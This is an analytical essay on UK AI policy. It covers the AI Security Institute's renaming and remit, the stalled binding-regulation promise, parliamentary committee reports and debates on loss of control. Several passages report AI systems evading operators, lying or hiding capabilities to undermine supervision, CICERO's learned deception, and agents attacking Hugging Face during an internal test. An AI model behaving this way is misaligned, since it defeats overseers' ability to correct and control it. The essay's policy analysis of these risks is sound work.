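The Law Gazette observed that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons: Britain found the declaration too vague, while the Americans objected to excessive caution. Downing Street denied following Washington. Its spokesperson said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. This statement is hard to accept at face value, because the American objections were already public and Kyle had told *Politico* the day before that the United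 States was an "unignorable force". Still, a government can consider an ally's views without taking instructions from it. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help companies keep working closely with American partners.

### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the new name three days later, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", he said, because they were scientists, not politicians. Most of his examples of danger involved criminals or hostile states. In one, thieves had used live deepfakes on a video call to impersonate bank officials and steal $25 million.

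The Institute would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. The team's first subjects would include ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Reports of such images to the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year, and the government was already planning to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing them. The Institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what frontier models could do in areas of science that are useful for both medicine and weapons.

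Kyle told the Institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a recent example of how suddenly AI could advance. He said the government would share the test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He assured companies that the tests were not "a barrier to market access".

On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new Sovereign AI unit would work with the company on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that its assistant Claude would help government agencies, and said the company would keep working with the Institute to evaluate models. The Sovereign AI unit was responsible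 for the agreement, which was not about testing. But the unit and the Institute belonged to the same department, which was now asking Anthropic for help with public services while its researchers looked for dangers in the company's models.

It is difficult to say how much the change in Washington influenced the renaming. Vance's speech can hardly have prompted the whole announcement, since a new team and an agreement with a company would normally take longer than three days to arrange, but ministers had known since November that Trump would be president. Kyle's disclaimer about freedom of speech suggests some American influence. The Institute's evaluation priorities in 2023 had included disinformation but not freedom of speech, so the disclaimer makes more sense as an answer to people who suspected that "AI safety" meant censorship, as some in the new American administration did. This evidence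 is circumstantial, and Kyle may have had British critics in mind as well.

### How far the work changed

Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start.

They were largely right about the research, but the official remit had been wider. In 2023, ministers listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things the Institute would evaluate. At the launch, the government gave tools for finding bias in training data as an example of what the Institute might produce. Rishi Sunak promised that it would examine everything from social harms such as bias to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias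 in AI*. But the first test results the Institute published, under its old name, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, models acting as agents, and the strength of safeguards.

In May 2025 the Institute published a research agenda. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published* lists the agenda's six areas of risk, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* describes a growing emphasis on safeguards, alignment and control. The table pairs these subjects with the closest priorities from 2023.

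| Evaluation priority, November 2023 | Nearest subjects, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abilities that could help a malicious person | Cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science |
| Harms to society, including bias and discrimination | Societal resilience, human influence |
| Strength of safeguards | Better safeguards |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, alignment, control |

None of the six descriptions mentions bias, but the agenda still included some harms to society. "Human influence" covers manipulation and deception, and "societal resilience" covers the effects of widespread use of AI on the economy and society. A researcher could study some present harms under either heading, but probably not the unfair treatment of women by a recruitment program.

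Loss of control remained on the Institute's agenda, and funding for it soon increased. In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". The agenda's "autonomous systems" included those that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, whether or not a criminal is involved.

The Institute's grants changed in a similar way. In January 2025 Clifford had recommended expanding its grants for "systemic AI safety". In March the Institute launched a Challenge Fund for research on preventing misuse, according to techUK (2025). That summer its Alignment Project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million from a budget of over £15 million, and invited applications from fields as different as cryptography and cognitive science (My Research Connect, 2025). The AI Security Institute (2026) announced that by February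 2026 the project had chosen its first 60 recipients and new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work either on how to keep an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, or on how to design a system that does not try. Safety researchers had been discussing these problems, known as control and alignment, for years, but the Institute now described the danger as a risk to "our collective security".

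Thian described the renaming as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and threats to security. This is true of ethics, but the Institute was funding more alignment research, which is largely about making AI systems reliable. By 2026 its stated mission, which would have suited either name, was to provide governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (UK government, *AI Security Institute*).

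### Four examples

The table sorts four dangers under "safety" and "security", and shows that the government was not using "security" in its ordinary sense. The second column applies the government's 2023 definition of safety, and the third shows whether a person intends harm.

| Example | Safety, as defined in 2023? | Does a person intend harm? | On the Institute's agenda in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
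| A recruitment tool rejects too many women | Yes | Usually not | No |
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model evades its operators | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The cyberattack and the pathogen are easy to classify, but the pathogen would be harder to classify if a vaccine researcher had designed it and it had escaped from her laboratory. Nobody would have intended any harm, so in ordinary English this would be a safety failure, yet a government would certainly treat it as a matter of national security.

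Kyle counted a danger as a security risk if it could threaten the country, even if no criminal or hostile state was behind it. The clearest example is a model that evades its operators, which may be pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it. Kyle warned that risks might come from "the models themselves", citing the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio.

Severity alone does not explain why bias was excluded. A fraud may cost one family its savings, while a biased recruitment tool used by hundreds of employers could keep thousands of people out of work. Kyle's other reason was that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination, but they can measure a difference without deciding whether it is lawful. If a tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications, a researcher can report those figures and leave the judgement to a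 court, much as the Institute reports how far a model gets in a simulated cyberattack and leaves the response to ministers.

The Institute also continued to study whether chatbots could change people's political opinions, a subject at least as politically sensitive as bias in recruitment.

A better argument for leaving bias out was that the Institute had a small staff with rare skills. Its main advantages were early access to frontier models and links with the intelligence agencies, neither of which is much help in examining an ordinary recruitment program. A specialist regulator could do that work better, if it had the staff.

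### Who would deal with bias instead

Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the Institute's scope. He said a range of harms might now go unaddressed, and it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Kyle had argued that security would build the trust people needed to adopt AI. Birtwistle thought that, after scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, neglecting bias could turn the public against the technology.

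Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more worried about training data. He said that if the government stopped asking companies what data they used, it might leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Other critics objected to what the Institute would do instead. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities would make this dangerous. Kyle had described the partnership as research into what the models could do, which is different from putting them to military use. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the Institute's focus on risk was already too narrow and wanted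 it to help people use AI instead.

The government answered Birtwistle's question in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) told her that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems do what their makers claim.

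The reply shows that the department had not abandoned the subject, but neither programme was a full substitute for the Institute. The challenge was apparently the £400,000 competition on fairness that the Lords had noted a year earlier, which was much less than the amount later raised for alignment. It could fund better methods of detecting bias but would not oblige employers to use them. Assurance can help a careful employer choose a recruitment tool, but a tool designed to copy past hiring decisions may work as its maker claims and still reject too many women.

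In February 2025, people harmed by ordinary AI systems lost the promise that skilled public researchers would look for bias in the most capable models. The Institute had not been an effective advocate for them, since it had no power to take up a complaint and the tests it had published were not about bias. But the loss mattered more because the equality regulator had no data scientists of its own when peers examined its resources in 2023.

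## Binding law: promises, bills and refusals

The Institute still depended on the developers' consent after its name changed. Labour had promised binding rules for the leading developers at the 2024 election, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of November 2026.

### What a binding law would contain

Binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers that can be enforced with penalties or orders. A company that builds frontier models might have to let outsiders test them before release, prove its safety claims, report dangerous incidents and stop work if a regulator told it to. In 2026 Britain had only voluntary commitments and the ordinary powers of existing regulators. The other arrangements in the table are proposals.

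| Arrangement | What a developer must do before release | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Whatever it has agreed to do | Ministers can complain, or name it |
| Existing regulators | Seldom anything specific to AI | A regulator can act later if someone breaks an existing law |
| An Institute with a basis in law but no power over companies | Nothing | The Institute can tell Parliament |
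| An Institute with a legal right of access | Hand over the model for testing | A penalty or a court order |
| Binding regulation, enforced by a regulator | Pass independent checks and report incidents | A penalty, or an order to delay or stop the release |

According to Computer Weekly, Ofcom and the data protection and equality regulators have no power to refuse a new AI product or to approve it in advance. Suppose a developer discovers just before a launch that its new model can break into hospital networks. No regulator could order the developer to hold the model back. If criminals later used the model to steal patients' records, the police could pursue them and the data protection regulator could investigate the hospital.

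The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed much of this to Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked him which regulators could block a risky system before its release. The main example he could think of was a 2025 data law that sets conditions for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check afterwards whether a company has complied (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, transcript).

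Putting the Institute on a statutory footing, by establishing it in an Act of Parliament, would make it harder to abolish. Such an Act would not by itself oblige companies to do anything, so every test could remain voluntary.

### The promise and its disappearance

In 2023 Rishi Sunak argued that a government should not write laws for something it did not yet understand. His ministers also cited flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation as reasons not to have an AI law, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a lawyers' commentary. Sunak still held much the same view in spring 2026, when he warned against Britain being a first mover.

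Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough records. The promise covered only a few developers, most of them American, and would have done little for someone rejected by an employer's recruitment program. But it would have bound those developers by law, where Sunak's policy had relied on voluntary agreement.

The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the commitment, and ministers planned to consult on a bill. A witness told the human rights inquiry, which opened a year later, that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the following year. Ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

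The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, although the government had promised new duties for AI companies two years earlier. Ministers instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", or supervised trials. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI, pointed out that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. The bill might therefore relax some of the existing duties on AI companies.

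Clement-Jones complained in June that Labour had abandoned its commitment without explanation. In the same debate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave an explanation only after Lord Harper, a Conservative, interrupted to ask for it (Hansard, 2026). She said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood their sectors and the risks in them. The government therefore wanted to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and online safety and data protection laws already applied to some of them.

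All of this was already true in 2024, when Labour made the promise, so it does not explain why the government changed its mind. The sector regulators' knowledge is a good reason to let the medicines regulator deal with AI in medicine, but the manifesto was about the companies that build the most powerful models, and no sector regulator is responsible for those. Lloyd did say "most" systems, which left room for an exception.

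### The power in the Crime and Policing Act

Ministers obtained one new power, in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with one another, search services and pornography sites. Narayan told the human rights committee that a chatbot might fall outside it if it neither connected users nor searched the live internet. The government therefore asked Parliament for a "permissive" power to close the gap.

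A permissive power allows ministers to make rules but does not require them to, and by October, as Rough found, they had made none.

The Act's emphasis on illegal AI-generated content also limits its use. It clearly suits a rule against chatbots that produce such content, but it is much less suited to a rule requiring OpenAI to hand over its next model for a test of hacking ability, because the danger would lie in what the model could do rather than in anything illegal it had written. Ministers who relied on the section for that purpose might well face a challenge in court.

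Still, the episode shows that the government was willing to legislate on AI when it could point to a specific harm. Narayan described meeting bereaved parents whose testimony about online harm had persuaded him to act quickly, but no one can give such testimony about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Lord Holmes and the debate of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who sat on the Lords AI committee of 2017, has done more than any other peer to keep the idea of a general AI law before Parliament. He has tried to create a single AI regulator through private members' legislation. Parallel Parliament lists his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill among the Lords bills of the 2024–26 session. Like most peers' bills, it did not become law.

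On 4 June 2026 Holmes opened a one-hour debate on the case for a "cross-sector" bill, which would apply wherever people use AI. He spoke of young people who don't know that AI has rejected them for jobs, and who would have little redress if they found out. He wanted to put principles such as transparency and accountability into law, have businesses appoint "AI responsible officers", and require labelling to protect creative work. These measures would help people affected by ordinary AI systems, but he did not propose any way of testing or stopping frontier models in the speech.

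Hansard shows that most speakers wanted some kind of legislation, but they wanted different things:

- Lord Harper favoured a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles. He opposed a single AI regulator.
- Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former judge, wanted one set of principles and preferably one regulator.
- Baroness Alexander of Cleveden and the Bishop of Hereford wanted rules that would apply while companies were developing their systems.
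- Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, wanted to make the Institute an independent statutory body.
- Baroness Harding of Winscombe wanted a commission like Baroness Warnock's on fertility treatment, followed by consultation papers, before any legislation.

This disagreement made it easier for the government to do nothing. Harper's bill would have put into law roughly what the Conservatives had proposed in 2023, and might have had little effect on a company training a frontier model. Harding's commission could have taken years. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, suggested that a committee of both Houses examine a draft bill. This might have helped members agree on one, but only the government was likely to produce a draft that could pass.

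Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, made the strongest argument for binding the frontier developers. He noted that Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because of what it could do, and argued that a company more interested in profit might decide differently. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson. He thought Anthropic had shown that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, because it had sent Mythos to the Institute for evaluation.

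Young's example covers only one company and one model. Three months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute first, after the White House had asked it to delay the Institute's access. Anthropic may have been as committed to safety as before, but the incentive Young described was not strong enough to guarantee a test before launch.

### Statutory powers for the Institute

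Tarassenko worried about the Institute's survival as well as its access. He told peers that a future British government might share Donald Trump's view of AI governance and could repurpose or close the Institute overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it a statutory body that would test advanced systems before and after release and advise the government and Parliament, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot.

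Andy Burnham's reorganisation seven weeks later was not meant to harm the Institute, but it shows how much a prime minister can do to a body that has no Act of its own. If the Institute had one, a government with a majority could still repeal it, but ministers would have to defend the repeal in both Houses.

Tarassenko also imagined the Institute advising on whether AI designed by AI was safe to use in Britain or should be banned. He suggested that ministers could act on the advice through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act by regulation. This would be quick, but Parliament normally has to accept or reject such regulations without amending them, so a minister could ban a technology, or lift a ban, with little scrutiny.

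Tarassenko's next opportunity was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of important services to manage risks to their networks. The bill covers 12 sectors. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May that ministers had included data centres partly because of the cyber risks to them. In the Lords, Tarassenko tabled three amendments to give the Institute statutory powers. One reason, according to Mondaq, was the attack of July 2026, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

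Without his amendments, the bill places its duties mainly on the organisations that might be attacked. A power company has to protect itself against an AI system that can break into networks, but the system's developer does not have to show it to anyone. It is odd if only the possible victims have legal duties, though better defences are still worth having because many attackers will use models beyond the reach of British law.

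Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the law to new sectors. The government resisted a single regulator, and some of its members feared that the bill was becoming too broad. The government's own 64 proposed amendments weaken that objection. According to Holmes, they would create a separate system for high-risk suppliers and could make companies submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance.

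In February Narayan had told the human rights committee that he had "seen no reason" to change the Institute's design to improve its access to models, though he would keep the question under review. The White House's request to the companies in September gave him such a reason, but a statutory power might not have solved the problem, because the companies were responding to their own government.

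### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, began its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and Narayan. Computer Weekly reported that witnesses on 29 October 2025 told the committee that the government's "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that AI can spread very widely.

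The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scans faces in public without consent. Existing law may offer some protection in each case, but people often do not know that a program has affected them, and there may be nobody who can explain its result.

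Members also thought the law let developers pass too much responsibility to their customers. An employer may be liable if a recruitment program it buys discriminates, even though the employer cannot see how the developer trained the program and may be too small to negotiate better terms. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), a submission to the inquiry, proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its system had not discriminated against a rejected applicant.

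The committee called for an AI bill with duties that increase with the risk. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a law that would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data, after a public consultation on the details. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. An independent oversight body would issue codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. According to *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis by the Brabners lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), the body could also test systems before they went on sale and withdraw risky ones.

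Chakrabarti's model for such a body was the medicines regulator. Drug companies do great good and employ many people, she said, but no developed country would do without one. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the Institute already helped companies to reduce risks before release. He was right that the comparison is imperfect, because a drug has a few intended uses, which a trial can examine, while a general-purpose model has far too many to test. This is a reason not to require approval for every AI product, but it is a weaker objection to examining a handful of frontier models for a few specific dangers, as the Institute already does when companies allow it.

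The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. When ministers did reply, they did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory Institute, and said they would keep the existing framework under review (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*). Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, accused the government of lacking urgency. He said that waiting in such a fast-moving industry would mean noticing the growing risks too late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish news report).

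### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons business committee, which also took on science after the summer's reorganisation, moved much faster. On 13 October 2026 it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the Institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed its first report four weeks later.

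The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking out. The companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models. That promise is much weaker if the company making it also decides what "unsafe" means, and according to the Society for Computers & Law, each company used its own threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it.

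The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' claims about safety.
4. Controls on training, testing and internal use are too weak, and so are the rules for containing a system.
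5. Developers need not provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. No public body has the power to restrict or halt a dangerous system.
8. Safeguards are inadequate for a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The MPs wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, delay or ban a release, suspend a service, and pause high-risk training and testing.

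Keeping the regulator separate from the Institute would mean that the Institute did not have to enforce the law against companies whose cooperation it needs for its research. But separation would only partly protect that cooperation, because a company's lawyers would treat the Institute's researchers much like inspectors if their findings could lead the regulator to stop a launch. The regulator would also need its own specialists, drawn from the same small group that the Institute already finds hard to recruit.

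The power to pause training is the most ambitious part of the proposal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using the system, so the incident would not have been covered by a law that applied only to product releases or by regulation at the point of use. A regulator needs some authority inside the company if danger can arise there.

A British regulator would have limited power to use this authority abroad. Narayan told the human rights committee that many of the people who build Google DeepMind's Gemini models work in London, and a regulator could give orders to a company there. It could not stop a company from training a model in the United States or China, where the committee acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered. It could ban the finished model from the British market, but someone abroad could still use it against British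 networks.

The two committees' bills would help different people. If a program wrongly flagged a worker for discipline, the worker would gain most from the human rights committee's proposals on transparency and redress. Those proposals would also cover developers, but the business committee was more specific about what might go wrong before a model has any customers. It recognised that one law might not be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules, a general duty to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

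The government's reply to the business committee was not due until January 2027. On 30 November, however, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how they managed risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. These aims closely match two of the ten gaps, but he presented them as goals for an agreement among the G20 countries, not for a British bill. The business committee had warned two weeks earlier that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported.

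### The case for waiting

Ministers and others have given several reasons for not legislating yet. Together they make an argument like this:

1. Nobody understands frontier AI well enough to write good rules for it.
2. Rules that Britain adopted on its own would discourage investment and leave it behind other countries.
3. They would damage relations with the United States, whose companies make many of the leading models.
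4. An Act would soon be out of date, while regulators and voluntary agreements can adapt.
5. Therefore Parliament should wait.

A law that approved or banned models would need all the knowledge Sunak thought was missing. The business committee's own list of gaps supports him, since the first is that nobody has defined an unacceptable risk. A regulator with the power to halt training but no agreed threshold would have to improvise, and a company could reasonably complain that it could not know the rules in advance.

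But how much Parliament needs to know before legislating depends on the duty. To make companies report incidents, Parliament would have to define an incident, which is much easier than explaining why one happened. To give the Institute access to models, Parliament would have to specify which companies must provide access. Both duties would produce the information that ministers lack, which is a reason to adopt them early.

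The government also knew more in 2026 than in 2023. Lloyd told peers that the Institute had tested more than 30 models. Ministers had learned less about the law itself. In 2023 a Commons committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 whether anyone had completed it, and he said he had not seen a single analysis of that kind. He knew of one gap, in online safety, which the government had acted on. Ministers had written to 19 regulators in January, but they asked how the regulators would enable safe innovation with AI. Waiting for better information is reasonable, but the case for it is weaker when nobody has been asked to collect that information.

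### The cost to business

Lord Young feared that red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts", and make Britain lose its place as third in the world in AI. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, called AI a winner-takes-all technology. He compared a country that restricted itself to the Aztecs, whose large army lost to a small but better-equipped Spanish one.

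These objections are strongest against a law that covers every business using AI. A start-up with five employees would struggle to audit its supply chain for human rights risks, though the committee did propose lighter duties for low-risk systems. The objections are much weaker against Labour's original promise to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful general models. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model, and preferred to back fields such as computer vision and drug discovery. Labour's promised rules would therefore apply to few British start-ups.

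Foreign companies might still respond by releasing their products later in Britain, or not at all. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph group, offered some evidence against this. The day before the June debate, Google had announced that it would give publishers more control over how it used their work, after the British competition authority introduced binding requirements for its search business. Google complied and stayed in Britain, but it already had a large and profitable search business there, so the example is weak evidence of how a company would decide whether to launch a new model.

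Some developers have asked for legislation themselves. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI laws that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. A large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, as Young would point out. But when the head of a leading developer proposes such duties, it is hard to argue that they would make the business unworkable.

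The business committee thought safeguards would help the economy, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is plausible, but a new law might also make some businesses more cautious.

### Relations with Washington

Young wanted Britain to develop any AI rules together with the United States, perhaps as part of trade agreements, and to base them on the American principle of free speech. A British AI law would make this harder if American companies and their government disliked it, and the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome it. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

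Having no binding rules for developers did not guarantee Britain good treatment from the US administration in 2026. The administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and in September it asked companies to hold new models back from the Institute. In July the Commons science committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

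But diplomacy restored the Institute's access within weeks, which might have taken longer if the two governments had been arguing over a British AI law. A legal right of access could also have forced companies to choose between London and Washington. If Parliament required Anthropic to hand over a model and the White House asked it not to, the company would have much more to lose by offending the White House. If it refused Parliament, Britain could fine it or ban the model, but a ban would deprive British hospitals and banks of a tool that might help them find weaknesses in their networks.

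Relations with Washington are therefore a serious objection to a law that relies on compulsory access to models before release. They are a weaker objection to protecting whistleblowers in British offices or requiring reports of incidents that affect people in Britain, because neither would require an American company to show an unreleased model to a foreign government before the US government sees it.

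### Laws that go out of date

AI systems change after release, as Ludlam and her colleagues point out, and an Act takes time to draft and bring into force. Harper warned peers not to repeat the experience of the Online Safety Act and still be discussing the legislation seven years later. Narayan told the human rights committee that "static" regulation might not suit a technology moving so quickly.

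An Act written around the models of 2024 would have aged badly, but Parliament can put lasting duties in an Act and leave the technical details to regulations or codes of practice. The Society for Computers & Law describes one such duty in the business committee's report, under which a significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment. The duty would apply to an updated model even if Parliament had not foreseen what the update would do.

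Ministers could also use flexible powers to weaken protections. Clement-Jones feared that they would use sandboxes to remove legal protections permanently, and the powers Tarassenko wanted for banning dangerous AI could let a later minister permit it. Parliament can reduce this risk by fixing the main duties in the Act, where only another Act can remove them, and letting ministers change only the tests and the list of models covered.

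Legislation is slow, which is also a reason to start early. If the government had introduced its promised bill soon after the 2024 election, Parliament would have had about two years to consider it before the attack on Hugging Face. Lloyd could answer that the bill might have been bad, and Harding that it would have lacked public consent. Both risks are real, but the government did not use those two years to publish a draft or set up the commission Harding wanted.

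## Loss of control: how superintelligence became a parliamentary subject

If a regulator orders a company to stop a dangerous AI system, the order only works if the company can stop it. From December 2025, a growing number of MPs and peers argued that nobody would be able to stop a superintelligence. A year later, the prime minister told a committee that AI might outpace human control.

### What loss of control means

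Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a briefing for one of the debates, the House of Lords Library distinguished a passive form, in which people stop supervising a system properly, from an active one, in which the system undermines supervision, for example by lying or hiding what it can do. Officials had made much the same distinction in 2023.

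Misuse differs from loss of control because the system is doing what a person wants. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself. Speakers mentioned the attack in all three debates described below. It showed how much a model could do alone, but it was still misuse because the model was following the spies' instructions. The police can look for a person who misuses AI, but arresting someone does little to stop a system that nobody directs.

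Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives a modern version. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, thinks that fewer than 100 top researchers may be driving the biggest advances in AI. If an AI could do their work, the company that owned it could run thousands or even millions of copies, and each generation might design the next.

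One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that this could make progress two to 20 times faster, though the gain might be smaller if the copies had to share the same computers for their experiments. Ministers have two months to answer a committee's report. In that time, AI would make four months' progress at twice the present pace, and more than three years' progress at 20 times the pace. Even a doubling would be a problem for Parliament, and a 20-fold increase would make its usual methods almost useless.

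Recursive self-improvement could happen without loss of control, since a company might leave all the research to AI and still be able to halt it. The worry is that people would have less time to notice a fault and would understand each new model less well. Ministers have not always distinguished the two ideas. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham used the term recursive self-improvement for systems that build themselves "without human control", while the Institute wrote only of an absence of human involvement.

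### The Westminster Hall debate

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he divided the subject into "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". On the last, he quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. He also described CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, which had learned to form alliances and break them when that was to its advantage. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, so this is evidence that a program can learn to deceive in pursuit of a goal, but not that it would deceive the people in charge of it.

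Mohamed wanted an AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI. Most other speakers had three minutes each and spent them on present harms, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, fraud, and the use of novelists' work without permission. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, however, asked the government to seek a global ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and under democratic control.

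Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car, though he accepted that general AI would be a new question. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, and that Britain was working with its allies on security standards. He did not mention superintelligence or the proposed ban in his speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. In a written answer a week later, he said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention".

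### Two debates in the Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had spoken in October of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". McCallum had also said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never mean any harm. Fairfax left out these qualifications and told peers about a film in which an AI prevents people from unplugging it. McCallum's speech is good evidence that MI5 thought the risk worth planning for, but it doesn't show that he agreed with Fairfax about its size.

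According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax called on the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it.

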